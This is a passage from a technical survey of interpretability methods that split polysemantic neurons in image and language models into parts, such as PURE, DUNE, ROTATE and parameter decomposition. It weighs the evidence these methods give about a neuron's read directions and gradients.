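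Even a model with perfect gradients would not reveal the cell's wiring, because different networks can compute the same function with different hidden units. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared digital twins of the mouse visual cortex and found that prediction accuracy doesn't fully determine a model's internal representations. It also cautions that digital twins are not mechanistic models of the brain's circuits. Goldin and colleagues could link their model's filters to two real pathways only because they could block one of them with a drug.

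The number of effective input directions also depends on the input space, as it does in a transformer. Finding out what a neuron itself does with its inputs requires varying the signals that reach it directly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues did this by injecting current into their simulated neuron.

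## Evidence from image networks

Researchers know every weight of an artificial image network, and several methods use the weights to split single neurons into parts. These methods cluster or compare contribution vectors, not gradients, so the groups they find are kinds of input and may not match the neuron's effective input directions.

### Sorting a neuron's strongest images

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, introduced the approach. They assume that each feature a neuron responds to has its own circuit of units in the layers below, and that a polysemantic neuron is one that several circuits share. They tested this on the next-to-last layer of three ResNets, which are convolutional networks that sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. For each neuron k, the method has four steps:

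1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each image, run a backward pass to the layer below and multiply each unit's activation by its gradient: R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i.
3. Cluster the 100 vectors with k-means. Each cluster center defines a "virtual" neuron.
4. Assign any new image to the virtual neuron with the nearest center.

The virtual neurons only label images, so the network does not change. In ResNet-50, the method separated one neuron's images into printed letters and orcas, and another neuron's images into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

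PURE sorts a neuron's examples into a preset number of clusters, so it does not count the neuron's concepts or directions. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used two clusters and repeated their tests with three, four and five, but they used the same number for every neuron in a given test. With two clusters, PURE also divides a neuron that responds only to chains. One of five randomly chosen neurons seemed to respond to three things, and two clusters separated those things poorly.

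### What the CLIP comparison measures

To evaluate the clusters, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron's activation and passed the crop through CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to images with similar content. If the clusters are good, the distances between these vectors should be small within each cluster and large between clusters.

They compared PURE with the method in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023), which clusters images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the image. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the layer's activations also varied with airplanes or boats elsewhere in the picture. Contribution vectors depend less on such details because they include only what feeds into the neuron.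 PURE's clusters were better separated than the activation clusters in all three networks, for every number of clusters from two to five.

Dreyer and colleagues also clustered the crops by appearance, using the image model DINOv2, and this did slightly better than PURE. But DINOv2 doesn't use the neuron's weights, and the neuron only determines which images to choose and where to crop them. A good CLIP score therefore shows that the images in a cluster look alike, but not that they activate the neuron through the same units.

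CLIP can also separate images that activate a neuron for the same reason. One neuron appeared to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills. With PURE, a single class can dominate the clustering when it supplies many of the images that activate a neuron most strongly. This happened with lacewings (a kind of insect) for one neuron and buckeyes (a kind of nut) for another, because the images within each class were so similar.

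### Splitting a channel with class labels

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) went further in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* and replaced a neuron inside the network with several new ones. Their method needs class labels and works on channels, which are convolutional neurons that the network applies at every position in an image.

Hesse and colleagues first looked for channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that matter for more than one class. A channel matters for a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's contribution to the class score on over 75% of that class's training images. For each pair of classes that a channel matters for, they averaged the channel's contribution vectors over the images of each class. If the cosine between the two averages was below 0.5, they called the channel polysemantic. Two breeds of dog would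 probably activate a channel through the same upstream channels and give a high cosine. They chose 0.5 because nearly all class pairs below it were also far apart in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

One channel mattered for digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a cosine of 0.47. To split such a channel, the method divides its weight vector w into three parts. A holds the weights from upstream channels that matter mainly for clocks, B holds those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and S holds the rest. One new channel gets A + S and another gets B + S. This counts S twice, so a residual channel with weights S enters the sum with a weight of −1:

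(A + S) + (B + S) − S = w

Across the layer's polysemantic channels, the new channel for a class had 114% or 125% of the original channel's activation on new images of that class, and the other new channel had −9% or −21%. The residual channel's activation was close to zero, so the shared weights hardly mattered. But Hesse and colleagues selected these channels because their contribution vectors differed between classes, so the result doesn't show how many polysemantic channels can be split this cleanly. The method also handles only two classes at a time, so it doesn't estimate how many concepts a channel responds to.

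### Splitting a neuron without labels

Bağcı, Hesse and colleagues designed DUNE to split neurons without using labels and to let the number of parts vary between neurons. Their main experiments use the last layer of DINOv2-B, an image transformer. The "neurons" they split are the MLP's 768 outputs, which the model adds to the residual stream. Each output is a weighted sum of the MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons, with no activation function applied afterward.

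For each output neuron, DUNE collects the strongest activations, scales their contribution vectors to length one, and clusters these vectors with HDBSCAN. It then averages the vectors in each cluster c, giving more weight to those that clearly belong there, and scales the average to length one to get r^(c).

The next step divides the neuron's weights among K subunits, one per cluster. For each hidden neuron j, DUNE looks for a group of clusters G in which j matters clearly more than in the others:

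ρ × (smallest absolute r_j^(c) in G) > (largest absolute r_j^(c) outside G)

Here ρ is a margin between 0 and 1. The subunits in the smallest such group share the weight W_j equally. If no group satisfies the condition, all K subunits share it equally.

For example, suppose a neuron has the weights (1, 1, 1) and two clusters with averages (0.9, 0.1, 0.42) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.42), and ρ is 0.5. The first weight goes entirely to the first subunit, because 0.5 × 0.9 is greater than 0.1. The second weight likewise goes to the second subunit. The third hidden neuron matters equally in both clusters, so the subunits split its weight equally. The subunits' weights are then (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), which add up to (1, 1, 1). DUNE also divides the bias so that its parts add up to the original bias. The subunits therefore add up to the original neuron on every input, including inputs not in the sample.

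DUNE chooses ρ separately for each neuron, from 20 values, to make each subunit respond much more strongly to its own cluster than the other subunits do. The exact value matters little, since the coherence score stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 when Bağcı and colleagues used one margin for all neurons and varied it from 0.05 to 0.95.

### Results on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with methods that learn new features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. Semi-NMF is an older method that approximates activations as sums of learned directions with nonnegative weights.

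The coherence score measures how similar the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit are in DINOv2's representation. For the simulation score, the researchers choose the concept that best explains a unit and use another model to estimate how strongly that concept is present in new images. The score is 100 times the correlation between the activations predicted from this estimate and the unit's real activations. Each new representation in the table is about eight times as large as the original layer.

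| Method | Coherence | Simulation | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3% |
| Transcoder | 35.79 | 17.16 | 79.70% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.18 | 25.67 | 78.28% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.56 | 33.01 | 81.26% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.92 | 31.80 | 82.86% |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.29% |

DUNE's subunits are clearly more coherent than the original neurons, and the model's accuracy does not change. But a simulation score of 34 means a correlation of 0.34, so a single concept explains only about 12% of the variance in a typical subunit's activity, and most subunits still respond to other things.

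The comparison with the other methods depends on the model and the measure. In the larger DINOv2-L, DUNE's simulation score was 30.24, below the Archetypal autoencoder's 37.23. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, splitting the neurons raised the simulation score only from 18.2 to 18.53. When three vision-language models compared sets of strongest images from DINOv2-B, they chose DUNE's in 67% of comparisons and Semi-NMF's in 78%.

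Changing the clustering method, like changing the minimum cluster size, affects the two scores differently. With k-means instead of HDBSCAN, coherence fell from 64.85 to 52.67, but simulation rose slightly, from 34.09 to 35.56. In a smaller setup, reducing the number of dimensions before clustering lowered coherence from 62.72 to 54.24 and raised simulation from 28.64 to 39.18. Another variant clustered the layer's raw activations and used the cluster centers as directions. It had the highest coherence, 80.08, but a simulation score of only 25.68. Bağcı and colleagues expected the high coherence because this variant builds its directions in the same space where the coherence score measures similarity.

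DUNE's 92% similarity between runs was higher than any sparse autoencoder's. The Archetypal autoencoder reached 87% and the simplest type 13%. However, the autoencoders started from different random weights in each run, while DUNE's runs differed only in rounding. A harder test would be whether DUNE finds the same subunits in a new sample of images.

### Removing a concept from captions

Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether changing the subunits has a specific effect. They gave the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision an image and asked a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They used gradient times activation to find the subunits that favored "Yes" over "No", then changed those subunits' activity and had the model describe the image again.

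Setting all the subunits that favored "Yes" to zero removed the concept from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects in the original captions. The same intervention on the original neurons removed the concept from only 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. Stronger interventions on the original neurons removed the concept from more captions but damaged more of the caption text. At the best setting for each method, the product of the removal and retention rates was 0.39 for DUNE, 0.32 for the best sparse autoencoder and 0.23 for the original neurons.

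The intervention tests effects on the output, so it is better evidence than a coherence score that the subunits correspond to separate parts of the model's computation. It doesn't show how many parts there are, because it can change many subunits at once.

### Where the factor of eight comes from

HDBSCAN infers the number of clusters from the data, but Bağcı and colleagues adjusted its settings to make DUNE's representation eight times as large as the original layer, the same size as the autoencoders' representations. The table shows three setups for the same layer of DINOv2-B.

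| Activations clustered per neuron | Minimum cluster size | Average subunits per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 3.96 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.41 |

The data still determine how the subunits are distributed among neurons. In the main setup, some neurons stayed whole while others split into up to eight parts, possibly more. With 60,000 activations, 673 of the 768 neurons split. But the average number of subunits per neuron depends on the settings, so "this neuron has five subunits" is meaningful only if the settings are given. Comparing neurons under the same settings is safer, although a neuron with many rare concepts could still appear simpler than one with a few common ones.

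Trying many settings is also slow. The main setup took 26 to 30 hours on one GPU for a single layer, although Bağcı and colleagues had not optimized the code for speed.

### DUNE on language models

Bağcı and colleagues also applied the procedure to the MLP outputs of two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, again choosing settings that gave about as many subunits as the autoencoders had features. Neurons averaged between 26 and 28 subunits. This is more than in the image networks, but the settings differed, so it does not show that neurons in language models respond to more concepts.

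The table gives the results for layer 16 of Gemma. The last column shows the best score among the sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

| Test | Original neurons | DUNE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description predicts which texts activate the unit | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| A language model spots the text that does not belong | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| A text encoder separates activating texts from others | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
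| A description predicts how strongly each text activates the unit | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

In the second test, the language model sees four texts that activate the unit and one that does not, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The results suggest that texts that activate the same subunit have little in common. When the test used only texts that activated the subunit to more than 75% of its maximum, the score rose to 38.3. The subunits are fairly coherent at their strongest activations but not at weaker ones. One reason may be that every subunit gets a share of the weights not assigned to any one cluster, so it responds weakly to many unrelated texts.

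Bağcı and colleagues split one Gemma neuron into 24 subunits and describe eight of them. One subunit responds to discussions of the Middle East and another to dates in error logs. A third responds to HTML and CSS code and a fourth to font settings in web design, which many people would count as a single concept. The number of subunits can therefore be larger or smaller than the number of concepts.

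### What the clusters show about read directions

DUNE's target neurons are linear in the layer below. Each therefore has the same gradient W on every input, like the river neuron, so all its clusters come from differences between the inputs. The same is true of PURE whenever only a linear map and a ReLU lie between the two layers.

We may still learn something from the clusters about the input space one layer earlier. Hidden neuron j, with weight vector v_j and pre-activation z_j, adds W_j σ(z_j) to the contribution vector and W_j σ′(z_j) v_j to the gradient with respect to the MLP's input. With ReLU, both terms are zero when the neuron is off. If two clusters' contributions come from entirely different hidden neurons, their gradients at the MLP's input will therefore usually differ.

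But contribution vectors can form two clusters even if the gradient at the MLP's input never changes. Suppose W is (1, 1), and the two hidden ReLU neurons have activities of 3 and 1 on images of dogs and 1 and 3 on images of violins. The contribution vectors are then (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their cosine is 0.6, so a clustering method could separate them. Yet both hidden neurons are on for all of these images, so the gradient at the MLP's input is always v₁ + v₂. To check whether the gradient differs between clusters, we could compute it for images from each one. DUNE's clusters would be a good source of images because they cover different kinds of input.

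### Do different concepts use different upstream units?

PURE, DUNE and the method of Hesse and colleagues all assume that a neuron's different concepts activate it through different upstream units. Hesse and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of polysemanticity. If a channel responded to clocks and cauliflowers through the same upstream channels, the two average contribution vectors would be nearly parallel, and the channel would be classed as having one concept. PURE would have no basis for separating the images, and DUNE would probably find one cluster and not split the neuron.

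The assumption could easily fail because the upstream units can be polysemantic too. A layer can also represent a concept as a pattern across many units, and two such patterns may use mostly the same units in different proportions.

The opposite error is also possible, because one concept can activate a neuron through different units. A neuron for dogs might get most of its input from snout detectors in close-ups and from fur detectors in other pictures, so its contribution vectors would form two clusters for one concept.

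There is good evidence that the assumption is often at least partly right. In all three ResNets, distances between contribution vectors matched CLIP distances better than distances between activations did. DUNE's clusters gave much more coherent subunits than random groups of weights, and the captioning experiment showed that the subunits have fairly specific effects. But these results are averages, and DUNE's results cover only the clusters it found, so they don't measure how often it misses a concept. To estimate that, we would need to take neurons whose concepts we know from another source, such as labels or planted directions, and count how often the contribution vectors fail to separate those concepts.

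### What exact reconstruction proves

DUNE's subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the split does not change the model. This is an advantage over autoencoders, but it is not evidence for any particular split. The table shows three ways to divide the weights (1, 1) of the neuron that responds to dogs and violins. In all three, the two subunits add up to the correct activity of 4 on both kinds of image.

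| Weights of the two subunits | Activities on dogs (3, 1) | Activities on violins (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 |

With a margin of 0.5, DUNE would choose the split in the second row, which separates the concepts only partly. The split in the third row separates them completely, but DUNE cannot find it because DUNE limits each subunit to between 0% and 100% of each original weight. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that this restriction favors divisions along individual units, and that training does not necessarily organize a network that way.

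We can choose all but one of the subunits freely and let the last one make up the difference. For eight subunits with 3,072 weights each, that leaves 21,504 free numbers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives a similar example for whole networks. We could take unrelated networks that are each good at one of the original network's tasks, then add a final component equal to the original minus the others. The components add up exactly to the original, and for each task one of them is enough to match its performance, but they might have nothing to do with how the original network works. In practice, Bağcı and colleagues' random groups also reconstruct every neuron exactly, but they are no more coherent than the original neurons.

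*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for dividing a network's weights into meaningful parts. The parts should sum exactly to the network's weights, they should be simple, and only a few should matter for any one input. It should also be possible to remove any combination of the parts that do not matter for an input without changing the output.

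In the removal test, removing the violin subunit when the image shows a dog lowers the neuron's activity from 4 to 2 with the first split and to 3 with the second, but leaves it at 4 with the third. The captioning experiment is a rough version of this test on DUNE. Setting the subunits for one concept to zero should leave the rest of the caption unchanged, but setting all the subunits that favored "Yes" to zero removed 44% of the other objects. Some of these subunits may have mattered for several objects, so DUNE's splits probably resemble the second row more than the third.

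Passing the removal test would show that a split separates the neuron's concepts, but not that the neuron has two read directions in the layer below. In the third row, for example, the subunits have different weight vectors and each responds to only one concept, but the neuron's gradient is (1, 1) on every image.

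## Evidence from language models

In a brief search, we found no study that clusters the raw input gradients of a single language-model neuron across contexts or measures their rank. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from methods that divide a neuron's inputs or weights in other ways. For each method, we can work out whether we could find the same directions from gradients.

The closest thing to a direct count is for whole layers. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examines a small two-layer transformer whose MLPs each have 256 ReLU neurons and no biases. In such an MLP, each combination of active neurons has its own linear map. On 220,738 sampled inputs, the first MLP produced 67,313 different combinations and the second 145,834. Any output that depends on the second MLP could have a different gradient for each combination. But the part of each gradient that passes through the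 MLP is a weighted sum of the same 256 weight vectors, so the rank of these parts is at most 256. The number of clusters could therefore be more than 500 times the rank, although, as with the CT networks, many combinations may give nearly the same gradient.

### Grouping the inputs of a GPT-2 neuron

An early paper, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, applies hierarchical clustering to contribution vectors ("neuron embeddings") at the MLP input of GPT-2 small. The method ran the model on 10,000 web texts and kept up to 100 examples per neuron that reached at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation. It took the first 100 such examples instead of the strongest 100 to get more variety.

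One neuron in the seventh of the model's 12 layers gave six clusters, two of which concern numbers of events. Another neuron had a common behavior and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. Each neuron had at most 100 examples, so the evidence for the rare behavior comes from about two examples.

To test the method, the paper compares it with clustering the MLP inputs without multiplying them by the neuron's weights. Across all neurons, multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. These distances measure how tight and well separated the clusters are, but not whether each one is a separate behavior. The paper also proposes using such distances to score how polysemantic a unit is, and tests adding the score to the training of a sparse autoencoder on a small digit-recognition network.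 The average distance between a unit's examples fell from 0.21 to 0.08, but the reconstruction error rose from 0.33 to 0.55, so a low score alone does not show that a decomposition is good.

Gradients at the MLP input could not separate the six clusters, because GPT-2's neurons are ungated and this neuron therefore has a single read direction. Gradients at an earlier layer might separate them if the clusters reach the neuron through different upstream units, but the paper did not test this. The number of clusters also depends on the coordinates used for the residual stream, as it would for any clustering of contribution vectors there.

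Shared words also make clusters harder to interpret. In the seventh-layer example, texts with the same final token merged first. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that shared word forms confound measures of how many features a model packs together. In the 12-layer models it examined, fewer than 1% of MLP neurons in any layer clearly distinguished between different senses of the same word. A cluster in which every text ends in "bank" may therefore reflect the word rather than a concept. *NeuronScope* clusters embeddings of text segments, which capture meaning more directly, but these embeddings do not include the neuron's weights, so the resulting groups are even further from read directions.

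The 75% threshold probably hides some patterns too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how distinctive a unit's activating texts are. Individual neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations. When the samples covered the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably compared with the transcoder's, and a neuron's activating texts formed several coherent groups. DUNE's subunits in Gemma were likewise most coherent at their strongest activations.

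### Splitting a weight vector by vocabulary

Splitting the river neuron's gradient, (1, 1), between its two features requires outside knowledge of which directions carry meaning. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) get this knowledge from the model's vocabulary in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their method, ROTATE, needs the model's weights but no text.

A language model ends with a matrix U that turns a residual-stream vector into one score for each token. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by U gives a list of scores as well. The method assumes that a direction with a single meaning gives a few tokens extreme scores and leaves the rest near zero. Kurtosis measures this:

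kurtosis = E[((z − μ)/s)⁴] − 3

where z is a token's score, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. It is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme. As a check, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that an earlier study had linked to single concepts. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and than 95% in OLMo 7B.

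ROTATE starts from a random reflection of the weight vector w, which keeps its length, and adjusts the reflected vector v to minimize

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favors a v with a few extreme tokens, and the rest keeps v close to w. The resulting v is a "vocabulary channel". The method then masks the channel's most extreme tokens and searches again, for 50 rounds. In a test with 20 rounds, the channels explained 78% of the length of w with masking but only 19% without it, because the search kept returning to the same channel.

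For their main tests, Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and split each neuron's gate vector, w_gate, into channels. A language model then wrote a description of each channel. In the first test, a language model given a separate prompt wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not, and a channel passed if the first set activated the neuron significantly more than the second. In the second test, a judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose which of five descriptions matched it. One description came from the neuron's channel that best matched the text and the other four came from other neurons, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues ran both tests on the sparse autoencoder features that best matched the same weight vectors.

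| Model and layer | Channels that pass the first test | Best autoencoder method | Random descriptions | Correct choices in the second test | Best autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE did better everywhere, but 29% to 54% of its channels failed the first test. Two simpler ways of splitting the weights by vocabulary did no better than chance in Gemma.

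A third test removes a channel from the weight vector, with v scaled to length one:

w_ablated = w − (w · v) v

For the river neuron, removing v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so the neuron stops responding to rivers and responds to error messages as before. Real neurons behaved similarly. Removing the channel that best matched a text brought the activation on that text close to zero, while removing another channel left it nearly unchanged. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the best-matching channel is the one with the largest dot product with the input, and removing a channel subtracts an amount proportional to that dot product. But this does not explain why a single channel accounts for nearly all of the activation.

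One check by Avrahamy and colleagues is harder to interpret. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, they looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the original vector's scores. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They see this as a sign that channels reveal tokens the original vector hides. But it also means that the whole vector gives a typical channel token about the same score as an average token, so the evidence that a channel belongs to the neuron has to come from the activation tests.

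Avrahamy and colleagues chose to run ROTATE for 50 rounds instead of trying to estimate how polysemantic each neuron is. A longer search would return more channels, so the number of channels does not estimate the number of concepts. The search is fairly stable, since channels matched across four random starts had an average cosine of 0.9. ROTATE also misses anything that does not align with the vocabulary, such as a neuron's sensitivity to position in the text.

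Gradients at the MLP input cannot separate these channels either. The gate vector g enters a gated neuron's gradient as a whole, multiplied by a single coefficient, so its channels always appear in the same proportions. Gradients can, however, separate g from the linear input vector i. One Gemma neuron in the paper has an activity of 2.76 on a text about negation, where i · h is 1.76, and of −4.53 on a text such as "it wasn't until 1817", where i · h is −2.25. Dividing activity by i · h gives gate factors of 1.57 and 2.01. These factors and the slope of GELU, Gemma's activation function, give gradients of about 1.97g + 1.57i and −2.43g + 2.01i. If g and i are perpendicular and equally long, the two gradients are 102 degrees apart, so a clustering method would easily separate the two texts, but it would not reveal that g contains one channel for "negative" and another for "until".

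Splitting a neuron's weights into channels helps describe its weaker activations. Avrahamy and colleagues did this with ROTATE for 150 Llama neurons, combined each neuron's channels into a description, and had a judge compare it with one based on the neuron's strongest activations. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the judge preferred the ROTATE description in 63% to 69% of comparisons. A rival method that combines the most strongly activating texts with the neuron's top tokens nearly tied with ROTATE on the top 100 texts but did worse on the weaker ones.

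### Weight matrices as sums of simple pieces

Adversarial parameter decomposition divides whole weight matrices instead of single neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model that they had trained themselves, with four layers, 67 million parameters and ungated GELU neurons. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

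W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + remainder

Each subcomponent has one read vector, V_c, and one write vector, U_c. It outputs U_c multiplied by the dot product of its input with V_c. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method shrinks unnecessary subcomponents, partly at random and partly in the combination that changes the model's output most, and penalizes any change in that output. Another penalty keeps the number of necessary subcomponents small.

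In the matrix that feeds the MLP neurons, row k is neuron k's weight vector. Leaving out the remainder,

w_k = Σ_c U_ck V_c

where U_ck is the k-th entry of U_c. The decomposition therefore assigns several read vectors to one neuron. For the river neuron, they could be a and b, since a + b = (1, 1). On a river text, b · x is zero, so we could remove the second piece without changing anything.

The neuron's gradient at the MLP input is σ′(z) w_k on every text, so we cannot recover a and b from it. If we first deleted the unnecessary subcomponents for each text, the gradient would be a on river texts and b on error messages. But those would be gradients of the modified model, and the two directions would come from the decomposition.

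Requiring each subcomponent to be rank-one doesn't by itself force the river neuron's weights to split, because both subcomponents feed the same neuron and so add up to another rank-one matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is needed. A single subcomponent needed for both rivers and error messages then gets a slightly larger penalty than two subcomponents, each needed half as often, get together. They are not confident that this is the best penalty, and a different one might divide the same neuron differently.

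There is some evidence that the number of subcomponents the method uses isn't determined just by the number available. The method had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times that of the main run, the number used stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features when more were available. However, these are totals for the model, not counts of read vectors per neuron. Some subcomponents also have more than one meaning. For example, one responds to scientific texts as well as to female names and other words about women.

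The reconstruction is good when it keeps most subcomponents. The original model's loss (its average prediction error) is 2.71. Keeping every subcomponent and dropping only the remainders gives a loss of 2.72. Shrinking the unnecessary subcomponents by random amounts gives 2.84, about what the original model reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only subcomponents with an estimated importance above 0.5 gives 3.02, equivalent to the original model's loss after 8% of its training.

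In the harder test, an optimizer searches for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents. The table gives the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition withstands a short search but not a long one, which finds combinations of pieces that matter a great deal even though they are labeled unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be undesirable, but they do not say how much is enough.

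One of their examples suggests how to test a list of a neuron's read directions. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents, the probability rises to 0.895, so the six look like a full explanation. But when an optimizer chose how strongly the other subcomponents were present, it brought the probability below 0.0005. A list of subcomponents chosen to withstand such changes had 150 entries, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. Similarly, if we keep only the part of a neuron's input that lies along the directions we found and set the rest to zero, our list of directions may look complete even if it isn't. It is safer to vary the rest in many combinations.

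### Neurons that read the surrounding text

Gradients through attention are usually hard to predict, but they are still manageable to calculate in the first layer of GPT-2 small. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied six of that layer's attention heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on which words they attend to.

A head's attention weights are exponentials of its scores, divided by their sum. For these heads the sum, after an adjustment for position, changes little between typical texts, because it averages over many words. Gibson therefore measured it once, on a single "calibration text", and treated it as a constant. The heads' combined effect on neuron j then simplifies to

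Σ_i p_i c_j(x_i)

where p_i is a weight for position i and c_j(x_i) is the contribution of the token at that position. The contributions come from the model's weights, so we can list the tokens that raise or lower each neuron's pre-activation without collecting texts that activate it.

Gibson kept the current token fixed at "the", placed it in the middle of the model's context, and selected at least 100 neurons with large contributions. Many respond to recognizable properties of the surrounding text. One responds to Commonwealth English. Tokens such as "colour", "favourite" and "NHS" raise its pre-activation, while "color", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. This neuron was not active on the calibration text, so its strongest examples there could not have shown what it responds to.

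To check the approximation, Gibson compared it with the heads' actual contributions on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It is less accurate for texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of". For example, it consistently underestimated how much the Bible activates a neuron that responds to religious texts. Newer models such as Llama encode position by rotating vectors inside each head, and Gibson expects them to be considerably harder to analyze.

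Here gradients could find the directions. If we take the gradient with respect to the normalized embedding at an earlier position, and freeze the normalization before the MLP, the value path through these six heads gives at most six directions, one per head. Since the heads have similar position weights and depend only weakly on content, these directions should mix in roughly the same proportions everywhere, and one direction should dominate. The pattern path adds at most one more direction per head, because in the first layer a head's query depends only on the current token and its position, and both are fixed. The gradients therefore have rank at most 12, although the neuron responds to hundreds of different words, which most people would describe as one concept.

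The pre-activation gradient would also work on a text where the neuron is off, as Gibson's method does. But the limit of 12 holds only while the current token stays fixed.

### What an average Jacobian keeps and loses

The Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026, uses gradients directly but combines them into an average. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it, for each layer ℓ, as

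J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers source positions t, the current and later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts. The matrix estimates how a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer. Combining it with the model's output matrix gives one vector per vocabulary token. Apart from the final normalization, this vector is the average gradient of the token's score. The lens takes a single activation and produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

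The averaging is meant to remove the details of each context. Suppose every gradient is the sum of a shared vector and a random variation of the same length, independent between prompts. A single gradient is then about 45 degrees from the shared vector. After averaging 1,000 gradients, the remaining variation is only about 3% as long as the shared vector. The paper reports that its qualitative results held when attention was frozen and when the number of contexts was changed, although readings from the first third of the model were noisy.

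The same averaging is a problem for counting read directions, because one average gradient per neuron always has rank one or zero. For the neuron that adds two ReLUs, the average over its three clusters is (2/3)(w₁ + w₂), which is not a read direction. A direction that appears on one in 1,000 inputs gets a weight of 0.001 in the average.

Averaging can also remove a direction that the neuron uses constantly. For example, if the gated neuron has g · h = 2 and i · h is distributed symmetrically around zero, the coefficient of g averages to zero because it is proportional to i · h. The average gradient is then 1.76i, which omits the gate vector g even though g determines whether the neuron is open. The gradient outer product matrix keeps both directions.

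In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) found substantial cancellation in real models. They split each Jacobian into the response to changes that lead toward other activations the model could produce and the response to changes that lead away from them. In the middle and late layers, the first part largely canceled when they averaged it, and lenses built from that part alone performed much worse than the full lens. So in those layers the average loses much of the model's response to realistic changes. This fits the mismatch that Ostrow and colleagues found between average and individual Jacobians.

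Individual gradients have a different weakness, since they describe only small changes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* used them to predict how replacing a whole component's activity would change the loss. In fully trained networks, the predictions were close to zero and often had the wrong sign. Integrated gradients, which average the gradients along the path between the original and replacement activity, predicted the measured changes accurately. Each average covers one change to one input, so it doesn't mix contexts as the lens does.

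Averages across contexts retain information that is stable between models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed lens vectors for 45 language, vision and multimodal models. For pairs of language models from different families, they measured how similarly the two models arrange 1,456 words, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and matching ones score 1. The score was 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers. Using only the output matrices gave 0.64. A rotation fitted on some words could also map a word's vector from one language model into another, where the mapped vector steered the second model toward that word with 92% of the effect of the best unrestricted linear map.

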